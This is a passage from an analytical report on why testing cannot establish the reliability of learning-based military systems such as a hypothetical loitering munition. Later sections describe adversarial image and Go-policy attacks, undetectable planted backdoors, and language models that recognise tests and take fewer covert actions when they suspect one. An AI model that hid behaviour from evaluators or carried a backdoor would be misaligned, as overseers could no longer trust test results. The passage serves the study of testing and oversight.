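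The best-known version of the calculation, in the RAND research organisation's report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), concerns driverless cars and treats each mile as a trial. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the developer would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, for an 80 per cent chance of showing this.

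As with aircraft, the number of trials a loitering munition needs grows in proportion to the reliability claimed for it. The enormous figures for aircraft do not apply directly, because nobody expects a munition to fail only once in a billion flights. An army at peace also cannot test its weapons on a real enemy, whereas a car maker can test on the roads its customers will use.

### A rare test condition can be common in war

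All these calculations assume that the mix of situations in testing matches the mix in use. Suppose that when the sun is low, the classifier mistakes a tractor with a raised front loader for an armoured vehicle half the time. The testers worked mostly around midday, so only 1 of every 10,000 test scenes shows such a tractor in low sun. The munition therefore fails in 1 trial out of 20,000, and the probability that it passes 2,995 trials in a row is

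(1 − 1/20,000)²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.86

So the tests have an 86 per cent chance of missing the fault. The army then uses the munition during the harvest, when farmers work until dusk, and 1 engagement in 20 involves one of these tractors in low sun. The munition attacks the tractor in half of those cases, so it fails in 1 engagement in 40.

The testers correctly concluded that the failure rate on their own mix of scenes was below 1 in 1,000. It was 1 in 20,000. The failure rate is 500 times as high in the field because the mix of scenes is different there.

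The testers would need about 60,000 more trials of the same kind for a 95 per cent chance of encountering the fault at least once. But if they had thought of testing tractors in low sun, five trials would have exposed it with 97 per cent probability. Efficient methods of choosing test cases exploit this difference.

Littlewood and Strigini also warned that tests of ordinary software predict its reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs it meets in use. They saw no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), a report by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that works for the US government, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues say the problem is greater for autonomous weapons. They expect that, even without an adversary,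 nobody will know how often such a system will meet each kind of situation. An adversary can also change those frequencies on purpose. If an enemy discovers which camouflage makes the weapon's classifier miss a tank, it will paint all its tanks that way, and a condition that was rare in testing will become the usual one.

### One model in every munition

A shared fault also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions every evening and averages one failure per evening. If the failures come from rudder motors that seize independently, the army will see more than five in one evening only about once in 1,700 evenings. If they come from a fault in the classifier that all the munitions share, the average can be the same, but the army may go 999 evenings without a failure and then have all 1,000 munitions fail on the next, when the light triggers the fault.

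This pattern makes a test campaign much less informative than its size suggests. Suppose the testers fly 100 munitions a day for 30 days, for a total of 3,000 flights, slightly more than the formula requires for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the conditions that trigger the fault occur on only 1 day in 1,000, there is a 97 per cent chance that they occur on none of the 30 days. For this fault, the campaign provides only as much evidence as 30 trials, however many munitions the testers fly each day.

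Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that a central difference between autonomous weapons and weapons whose targets people approve is that copies of one program can all make the same mistake at once. People make mistakes too, but they judge the same situation differently, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake simultaneously. A fleet running one program could therefore cause a disaster even if each weapon made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Sparrow and colleagues call these shared mistakes "coherent failures", which could affect weapons with the same design and training across a whole force at the same time.

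Scharre reasons from general principles here and offers no measurements. Soldiers can also share a mistake, for example when they all receive the same false report about a convoy. But the report affects only the soldiers who believe it, whereas every copy of the classifier has the same faults.

The damage from a fault depends on how many weapons are in use before somebody notices it. Scharre compares a loitering munition, which can destroy at most one wrong target, with a reusable drone that could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition. Operators of the munition can stop launching after the first bad report, although they may not be able to recall those already in the air. An army could limit the damage by launching a few munitions at a time and checking the results, but it would give up the mass attacks that make cheap munitions attractive.

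Another possible remedy is to install different classifiers in different munitions, or to put two in each and attack only when they agree. Butler and Finelli describe a test of this idea in ordinary software, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately produced versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. A tractor with its loader raised against a low sun is probably hard for any classifier, and classifiers trained on the same photographs would also share any gaps in them.

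Separate versions did improve reliability in these experiments, but by much less than they would have if they failed independently, and the size of the benefit is hard to measure by testing. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers who ran them for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure, and might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

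### What retraining does to the evidence

When a test reveals a fault, the developers change the component, so the earlier successes belong to a version that the army will not use. Littlewood and Strigini note that most statistical models of software testing assume that every correction works, although there is no limit to how much worse a bad one can make a program. In their view, developers can be confident that the corrected program is even as reliable as it was before only after running it for a long time without a failure caused by the correction.

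Retraining makes this harder, because it can change any part of the classifier's behaviour. The old results still have some value, since the airframe and motors are the same and a lightly retrained network will probably treat most scenes as its predecessor did. But the developers have no obvious way to calculate how many new trials the old results can replace. Littlewood and Strigini observed that no convincing measure of similarity existed even for ordinary programs. A cautious tester would therefore count only the trials of the new version. A classifier retrained every month would then need about 36,000 trials a year to support a claim that it fails no more than 1 time in 1,000.

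A system that learns in service doesn't even have a fixed monthly version to test. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate conclude in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (2018) that such systems need periodic regression testing, which means repeating tests to see whether anything that used to work has broken. They add that testers would also have to predict how a system's behaviour might change after deployment, which traditional testing does not include.

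Repeated retraining also weakens the 95 per cent guarantee. Suppose the developers test a version until it fails, retrain it and start again, but every version still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each trial. Each version then has a 5 per cent chance of passing 2,995 trials in a row by luck. By the fourteenth version, the chance that at least one has passed is 51 per cent. An official who sees only the successful run can't tell that earlier versions failed, and so needs the record of those failures to judge what the run proves.

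Even when every correction works, reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini report data from tests of a command and control system whose engineers corrected the program after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Correcting one of these improves the program very little and may introduce a worse fault.

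### Can an army manage with fewer trials?

A defender of testing could reply that armed forces seldom need the reliability of an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects troops from the enemy is also more likely to contain faults. Modest targets are much easier to demonstrate. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, which a well-funded programme could afford. Even for driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock found that 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show a crash rate no higher than the reported rate for human drivers, and 100 cars could cover that distance in about a month.

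This is a good reply for some failures, such as a munition that never finds its target, because the army loses $50,000 and can launch another. The reply is weaker for attacks on civilians, because the harm grows with the number of launches. If an army accepts a wrongful attack in 1 launch out of 100, it accepts about 100 such attacks when it launches 10,000 munitions. The two kinds of failure therefore need separate maximum rates, and the stricter one will determine how many trials the programme needs.

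Prior knowledge can also stand in for trials. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model that includes it, an observer's earlier confidence counts as b extra hours of running without failure, and the chance of surviving another t hours becomes

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

If the army wants even odds that a component will run for a million hours but can test it for only 1,000, b has to be 999,000. This means that 99.9 per cent of the evidence comes from prior belief and the rest from testing.

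Whether this is reasonable depends on where the belief comes from. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the US military already relies on analysis when it fields systems containing explosives. These analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, rates too low for anyone to test. Engineers can make such estimates because they understand the physics and chemistry of explosives, but they have no comparable theory of what a classifier will do with an unfamiliar image.

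A developer's track record adds a little evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a team whose last eight classifiers all met their targets has a 90 per cent chance of meeting its target with the next. This is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new task resembles the old ones.

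The last part of the reply is that an army can restrict where and when it uses the weapon. Scharre assumes that autonomous weapons could already operate lawfully in a few settings, such as undersea, where there are no civilians, if their area and time of operation are tightly limited. Sparrow and colleagues add that ordinary methods work well for systems with only a few inputs, such as anti-lock brakes. Narrow operating limits make the trials much more relevant, though the number needed is still about 3/p. If the makers allowed flights only around midday, the munition would almost never encounter a tractor in low sun, and its failure rate in the field would be much closer to the rate in testing.

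But a restriction helps only if it excludes the conditions that cause failures. The makers have little reason to forbid flights in low sun until they suspect that low sun is a problem. A camera image also has thousands of pixels, so even images of midday farmland vary far more than the few readings that control a car's brakes. Some restrictions are hard to enforce, too. A few lines of code can prevent a launch after three in the afternoon, but to stay over open farmland the munition would need an up-to-date map or another classifier, which would have to pass its own tests.

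## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in use?

A test result reliably predicts performance in war only if conditions resemble those of the test, nobody exploits the system's weaknesses, and the system has no behaviour that stays hidden during tests. In war, conditions change and the enemy looks for weaknesses. Hidden behaviour is mainly a concern with sabotaged components and with language models, some of which can detect when they are being tested.

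### Unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a system and those in which troops use it. Sometimes only the mix changes, as when the harvest brings out more tractors at dusk. But troops may also meet conditions that no test included. Let s be the share of engagements in untested conditions, p the failure rate in tested conditions and q the failure rate in untested ones. The failure rate in use is then

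(1 − s) × p + s × q

Suppose testing has shown that a weapon fails in fewer than one in 1,000 engagements under the tested conditions, but one engagement in five takes place in untested conditions. The failure rate in untested conditions could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the overall failure rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. More trials in the tested conditions would hardly narrow this range, because they provide information only about the failure rate in those conditions.

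An experiment that US Air Force general Daniel Simpson described in December 2021 suggests how high q can be. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target-recognition program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an angled view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down. With the second sensor, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time.

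The 90 per cent was the program's confidence in its own answers, and Simpson gave no figure for its accuracy with the first sensor, so the result does not mean that accuracy fell from 90 to 25 per cent. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent in "real conditions", but Defense One mentions only the change of sensor, angle and number of missiles. Because all three changed together, nobody can tell from this account which of them caused the low score. The evidence is also just one general's spoken summary. Still, 25 per cent is plausible, because Shaya's radar networks were right only 26 per cent of the time when the viewing angle changed by 45 degrees.

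Simpson was more worried by the false confidence than by the low accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that for every confidence level c

P(correct, given confidence c) = c

A well-calibrated program gets about 10 out of 100 answers wrong when it gives them with 90 per cent confidence, whereas the Air Force program would have got about 75 wrong. The hypothetical loitering munition attacks when its classifier's score passes 0.9, perhaps because classifications with scores above 0.9 were nearly always right on the test set. Such classifications may be wrong more often in new conditions, so the threshold can't be relied on to stop the munition from attacking when its classifier is wrong.

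Testing in more varied conditions could catch more of these failures, and the Air Force did discover the problem in an experiment. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited by Defense One, attributes such failures to training data with too many images from one type of sensor or viewpoint. Developers of driverless cars can collect more images of pedestrians, but Chinese and Russian missiles are harder to photograph, and armed forces often have plenty of overhead imagery but little else. Developers therefore increasingly generate artificial images from real ones. These can show a missile from a new angle, but only real recordings can confirm that they resemble what a new sensor would capture. Field trials also can't cover conditions that nobody thought of or that testers couldn't stage.

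### People who try to avoid detection

An enemy changes the conditions on purpose. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes how Marines did this to a robot that the research agency DARPA had built to detect people approaching a squad. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the Marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot without being detected, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him. Business Insider adds that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, so the Marines had to cross open ground.

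Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre the story. Task & Purpose gives no detection rate for Marines who walked normally. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023. A detector trained on more varied images might well recognise a somersaulting Marine. A Marine under a box is harder to detect because the box hides the person completely, but a human guard would wonder why a box was moving.

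This was also a good test, because in one day of trying to win, the Marines exposed a weakness that six days of cooperative walking had not. It cost almost nothing and required no knowledge of machine learning, so armed forces could include a day like this in every field trial. But the Marines used only the tricks that occurred to them, whereas an opponent with a computer can search for weaknesses systematically.

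### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier mislabel it. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which small alterations made networks classify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. Williams and Yampolskiy note that changing a single pixel is sometimes enough.

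Ordinary testing is unlikely to find these errors, and a simple explanation that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014 shows why. For small changes to an image, a classifier's score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the n pixel values:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an image has n pixels, whose weights are all of size w, some positive and some negative, and every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε. If the changes are randomly up or down, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about εw√n. An attacker who chooses each direction according to the sign of the pixel's weight moves the score by εwn. That is √n times as much, or about 316 times for an image of 100,000 pixels. Testers could therefore add random noise to millions of photographs without seeing an error that an attacker can produce immediately.

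Systems that learn by trial and error can fail in similar ways. Williams and Yampolskiy report that Uesato and colleagues disturbed such a system in deliberately harmful ways and found failures that random disturbances would have been extremely unlikely to trigger. Williams and Yampolskiy also cite Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that classifiers can be deceived because they use patterns that people can't see but that do help predict the right answer. Training can discourage a classifier from using these patterns, but this lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Developers who choose the classifier with the best test score may therefore choose one that is easier to deceive.

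It is less clear how much of a threat adversarial attacks pose on a battlefield. In RAND's study of such attacks on military AI, many of the experiments assume the best case for the attacker, who can alter the digital image directly and has full access to the network. Success rates also depend on the particular model, according to the study. A tank crew would have to change the tank's physical appearance in a way that works from many angles against a classifier whose weights are secret.

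Some physical attacks are cheap, however. Amoroso and colleagues describe how researchers used a low-cost projector to change the lighting on a stop sign, which an AI system then read as a 30 mph speed limit. An army's changes also don't need to be imperceptible, since soldiers already cover their vehicles with paint and netting.

Reim (2020) reported in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing* that the Pentagon was worried AI could be deceived into ignoring real targets or seeing targets that do not exist. If an enemy can make a bus or a friendly vehicle look like a tank to the classifier, the munition may kill the people inside.

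### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

The most thorough experiments on this problem involve Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions, called "visits", during that search. At 64 visits per move, it is already superhuman.

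Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It practised against early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

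The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from ending the game too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the corrected version. When they repeated the training against this version, the new attacker learned a different attack, in which it led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This "cyclic" attack beat the corrected version in 95.7 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

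A conventional test would not have predicted this. The attacker loses to amateurs at Go, while KataGo is stronger than the best human professionals. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness.

Ring positions were then added to KataGo's practice games. Wang and colleagues' old attacker became almost useless against the new networks, but it recovered much of its strength after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three kinds of defence against newly trained attackers:

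- **Practice positions.** They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had practised on more of the ring positions.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, they trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to beat it, with 18 per cent of KataGo's practice games in each round played against the latest attacker.
- **A different network.** KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly.

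All three defences failed, as the table shows.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move by the program under attack | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| Practice positions, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
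| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
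| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a position where the rules forbid it to recapture. Most of the other successful attacks used some kind of ring. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, confirmed that the separately trained attacker and the one that beat the vision transformer still used cyclic attacks. These variations look minor to people and are all about equally easy for them to defend against. KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea.

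The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker did well at 512 visits but almost always lost at 4,096, and more training did not help. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks may fully defend it. But training the separate attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the program it beat at 512 visits.

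In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result. Alternating the two kinds of network layer reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. But they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, not against an attacker trained to beat the new network. Tseng and colleagues' defences also worked against old attacks but failed against new ones, so this result is weak evidence of how the network would do against a new attacker. The KataGo project has released stronger networks since these studies, including one in April 2026, so the win rates in the table may not apply to the current program.

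### How much adversarial testing can prove

The exploitability of a strategy π measures how much an ideal opponent could gain from its weaknesses:

exploitability(π) = max_σ u(σ, π) − v

Here u(σ, π) is the average result that an opponent using strategy σ gets against π, and v is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In a game as large as Go, nobody can search every σ, so researchers train an attacker and use its result as a lower limit on the best result possible against π. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, though a failure may only mean that the attacker got stuck. This happened in Tseng and colleagues' experiments, where some attackers from the middle rounds did poorly against their opponents, but the attacker from the last round beat all of those opponents.

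More training can make a system harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing against itself. Programs trained to exploit an early version of Solly won about 1.0 unit per round on average, but those trained against more advanced versions won only about 0.25. Even the advanced versions could still be exploited, and a better attacker might have won more.

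*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of the card game Legends of Code and Magic, found that how well a program played in ordinary games was a poor guide to how easily it could be exploited. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The researchers trained only one such opponent for each program, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

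There are good reasons not to apply the Go results directly to weapons. Wang and colleagues' cyclic attacker took 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or about three weeks on 100 of them, and could play an unlimited number of games against an exact copy of its victim. An enemy army would not normally have a copy of the weapon's software. Used unchanged against two other strong Go programs, the attacker won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games. A Go game also lasts hundreds of moves, which gives an attacker time to set a trap, while the munition's final approach may last a few seconds.

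But secrecy protects less than those low win rates suggest. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack by hand. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. An enemy could similarly learn by watching which vehicles the munitions attack and which they ignore, or by recovering and studying an unexploded munition. Defending a Go program should also be unusually easy, as Tseng and colleagues point out, because the program is far better than any human, the rules allow few moves and it trains entirely by playing against an opponent.

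Armed forces should include in their tests people and programs that search for the system's weaknesses. A useful test report would state how much computing power these attackers had, what they knew about the system and how long they tried, because a failed attack is evidence only that the system can resist attackers with similar resources. The testers would also have to train new attackers after every correction to the system, because repeating the old attacks would show only whether it has learned to resist those.

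### Planted faults that no feasible test can find

A fault planted by a saboteur can be much harder to find than a natural one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers a contractor who trains a model for a client and secretly plants a backdoor, a fault the contractor can trigger later. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the contractor can make the backdoor undetectable to anyone who can only submit inputs and look at the answers. A tester with a realistic amount of computing power has at most a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the sabotaged model and a sound one give different answers. But the contractor, using a secret key, can slightly alter almost any input to get the answer they want.

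More testing doesn't help, for roughly the same reason that a long password is hard to guess. If the fault appears only when an image contains one particular pattern out of 2⁶⁴, a tester who tried a million patterns every second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for certain simple kinds of network, even a tester who can read all the weights can't tell the sabotaged model from a sound one.

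The theorem shows that such faults can exist, but not that anyone has put one in a weapon. It also doesn't apply to accidental faults like the munition's tractor fault, which a tester will find by photographing enough tractors at dusk. Protection against sabotage has to come mainly from measures other than testing. An army can control who trains its models and who supplies the data, or train the final version itself. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that, for some mathematically simple tasks, a client can remove the effect of a backdoor without first finding it. It is unknown how well this would work for an image classifier.

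### Language models that recognise tests

A system might also behave well because it is being tested. This doesn't require intelligence. In 2015, American regulators disclosed that the software in some Volkswagen diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test and reduce the car's pollution during the test. Engineers had written that behaviour into the code, but large language models can pick up signs of a test without anyone designing them to.

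In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked language models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

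Recognising that it is being tested can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its users. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models have since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

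An agent that recognises when it is being tested could distort the results. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10 per cent of tasks when it has not recognised a test and never when it has. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the testers will observe a violation rate of 2 per cent (0.2 × 10 per cent) rather than 10 per cent.

This is a practical concern for armed forces that want to use language-model agents, which researchers have already studied in command and control. Such an agent reads orders, messages and descriptions of its situation, any of which can reveal that an exercise is not real. By contrast, researchers have not shown that narrow vision or flight components recognise tests. The munition's classifier receives a single image and returns a score, and its training does not reward it for behaving differently during tests.

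The classifier could still do better on a test range than in use by relying on a shortcut, such as the range's muddy ground. This could be mistaken for test recognition. Testers can expose the shortcut by moving the vehicles to a new place, but keeping the test secret would make no difference.

Testers can make a test harder for a language-model agent to recognise by building it from records of real work, or by checking what the agent does during routine use. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the field and treat a large difference as a warning. These methods work best for tasks such as summarising reports, because there are many real examples and mistakes do little harm. Testers can't covertly give an agent real control of an attack to see whether it breaks the rules, so they have to simulate the decisions that matter most. In those simulations, the agent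 also has the most opportunity to notice that something is artificial.

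## How are learning-based military systems tested today?

Armed forces test a learning-based weapon in stages, from checks on its training data to monitoring after troops receive it. A later stage can catch a fault that an earlier one missed only if it uses different data, conditions or assumptions. Most of the detailed public guidance on these stages is American and recent.

### Official guidance

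The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, describes the traditional process. An aircraft had to pass developmental testing before operational testing began, and went back a stage if it failed. This worked well for about 70 years, but it does not suit AI, because developers have to keep retraining it as conditions change. One speaker told the study committee, "We are not classically trained to do this", and the committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI.

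Two guidebooks have since filled part of the gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. This is partly because small changes in the input can alter the output, and the output depends in complex ways on the training data, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. The guidebook advises testers to join a project at the start of development and to supplement physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a system. It leaves a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning, and more detail on how to validate data and models, to later editions. The loitering munition's flight policy comes from reinforcement learning, so the guidebook would give its testers limited help.

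The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), issued seven months later, covers whole systems that act physically without continuous human control. It warns that the requirements for these systems are often incomplete, subjective or untestable, and that black-box components have "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It recommends many of the methods below but states that it is not a directive, so programmes can choose which parts to follow.

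### Checking the data and the components

Before the network exists, testers can sort the munition's 100,000 photographs by vehicle, ground, light and viewing angle, and count how many fall into each combination. The counts would show that every tank stands on mud, or that hardly any tractors appear in low sun. This check covers only features that somebody thought to record.

A second team can also relabel a sample. Suppose 2 per cent of the photographs show tractors with raised loaders that the first team marked as armoured vehicles. If the second team labels 300 photographs chosen at random, the chance that none shows such a tractor is 0.98³⁰⁰, about 0.2 per cent. The check takes little work and would almost certainly expose the mistake, unless the second team follows the same faulty instructions.

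Testers check the training data to see what a network could have learned, and run component tests to find out some of what it has learned. Component test results are more useful when broken down by condition. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 test photographs show a tractor with a raised loader in low sun, and the classifier gets half of them wrong. Those ten errors lower its overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, but a table of results by vehicle and light would show an error rate of 50 per cent. The table still cannot reveal a shortcut that works throughout the test set, so testers also need photographs from a new place or altered images, such as Shaya's radar images with the vehicle blanked out.

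### Simulation and hardware in the loop

Next, testers run the flight policy in a simulator. They can place the vehicle at every distance from its target and in every part of the search area, which would expose both the policy that crashes when the target is far away and the one that always flies to the centre. But a simulator contains only what its makers put into it. If the test includes the classifier, it receives computer-generated pictures and may respond to them differently than it would to real ones.

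In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the munition's own computer runs the software while a simulator supplies artificial sensor signals. Suppose the classifier takes 5 milliseconds to process an image on the developers' server but 80 on the munition's small processor. At 40 metres per second, the munition travels 3.2 metres while the classifier processes one image. Developers also often round a network's weights to make it fit on a small processor, so the network in the munition differs slightly from the one that passed the component tests. Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal both problems. It is no better than ordinary simulation at revealing a shortcut the network has learned, because both use the same images.

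### Live trials and operational tests

A live trial tests the whole munition in real air and light, with real vehicles. It is the first stage that can show how the flight policy's approach affects the images the classifier receives, and whether the simulator was wrong. To save munitions, testers can mount the camera and computer on a crewed aircraft and record the classifier's decisions on thousands of vehicles, including civilian traffic. But the crewed aircraft does not fly as the policy would, so this method does not test how the policy and classifier interact. Test ranges are also uncluttered, with few farmers or school buses, and often use the same old tanks as targets.

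Operational tests help find built-in faults mainly because soldiers create situations the developers did not plan. They may launch the munition at dusk, for example, because that is when they need it. But the troops who play the enemy are colleagues working under safety rules, and no test can put real civilians at risk.

### Monitoring after fielding

The National Academies committee was certain that AI models would meet conditions absent from their training data, so it wanted testing to continue in service. Aircraft would record their sensor data and send it back for retraining. The committee noted that some self-driving cars save data from moments when the driver and the software disagree, which are likely to be informative. It also warned that such commercial systems rely on fast, constant data links, which forward units often lack in a war.

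The munition is even harder to monitor. It has no driver who might disagree with its decisions, and the impact destroys the evidence unless the munition has already transmitted its images. If it hits a tractor that its classifier scored as a tank, its data will show a successful attack. The army would learn of the mistake only by checking the site with another drone or someone on the ground. Monitoring can thus reveal faults that every earlier stage missed, but only if someone checks for them, and only after they have done harm.

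### Designed experiments

The number of possible test conditions is enormous, so the choice of cases matters as much as the stage. Testers could start from a standard scene and change one condition at a time, but this misses faults that depend on a combination. A designed experiment varies several conditions together in a planned pattern. Suppose testers show the classifier 200 civilian tractors in each of four conditions and count how many it mistakes for armoured vehicles:

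| | Loader lowered | Loader raised |
|---|---|---|
| High sun | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Low sun | 2 per cent | 50 per cent |

Starting from a lowered loader in high sun, raising the loader adds 1 percentage point, and so does lowering the sun. Someone who tried only these two changes would expect about 3 per cent when both occur together. The difference is the interaction between the two conditions:

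(50 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 47 percentage points

The experiment reveals the fault because it includes the fourth condition. With many factors, however, testing every combination soon becomes too expensive.

### Combinatorial coverage

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every combination of two settings, or of three, appears at least once. With three factors that each have two settings, there are eight full combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

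| Test | Sun | Loader | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Lowered | Steep |
| 2 | High | Raised | Shallow |
| 3 | Low | Lowered | Shallow |
| 4 | Low | Raised | Steep |

Testing every combination of six factors with three settings each would take 3⁶ = 729 tests, but 12 well-chosen tests cover every pair of settings and 33 cover every set of three. Studies at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supported testing these smaller combinations in ordinary software, because most of the failures they examined depended on one or two factors, and none on more than six.

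Test 4 in the table includes a raised loader in low sun, but none of the four tests will reveal a mistake that the classifier makes only when the munition also approaches at a shallow angle. With a learned component, testers also need several examples of each combination, because "raised loader, low sun" describes many different images. If the classifier gets half of them wrong, a single test has an even chance of passing. And if nobody lists the height of the sun as a factor, the tests can all take place at noon and still cover every pair on the list.

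### Adaptive stress testing

Instead of planning every case, testers can have a program search a simulator for failures. In adaptive stress testing, which researchers introduced in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, the program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as gusts and sensor errors. It looks for the most likely sequence x₁, …, x_T that ends in a failure, which means making

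p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T)

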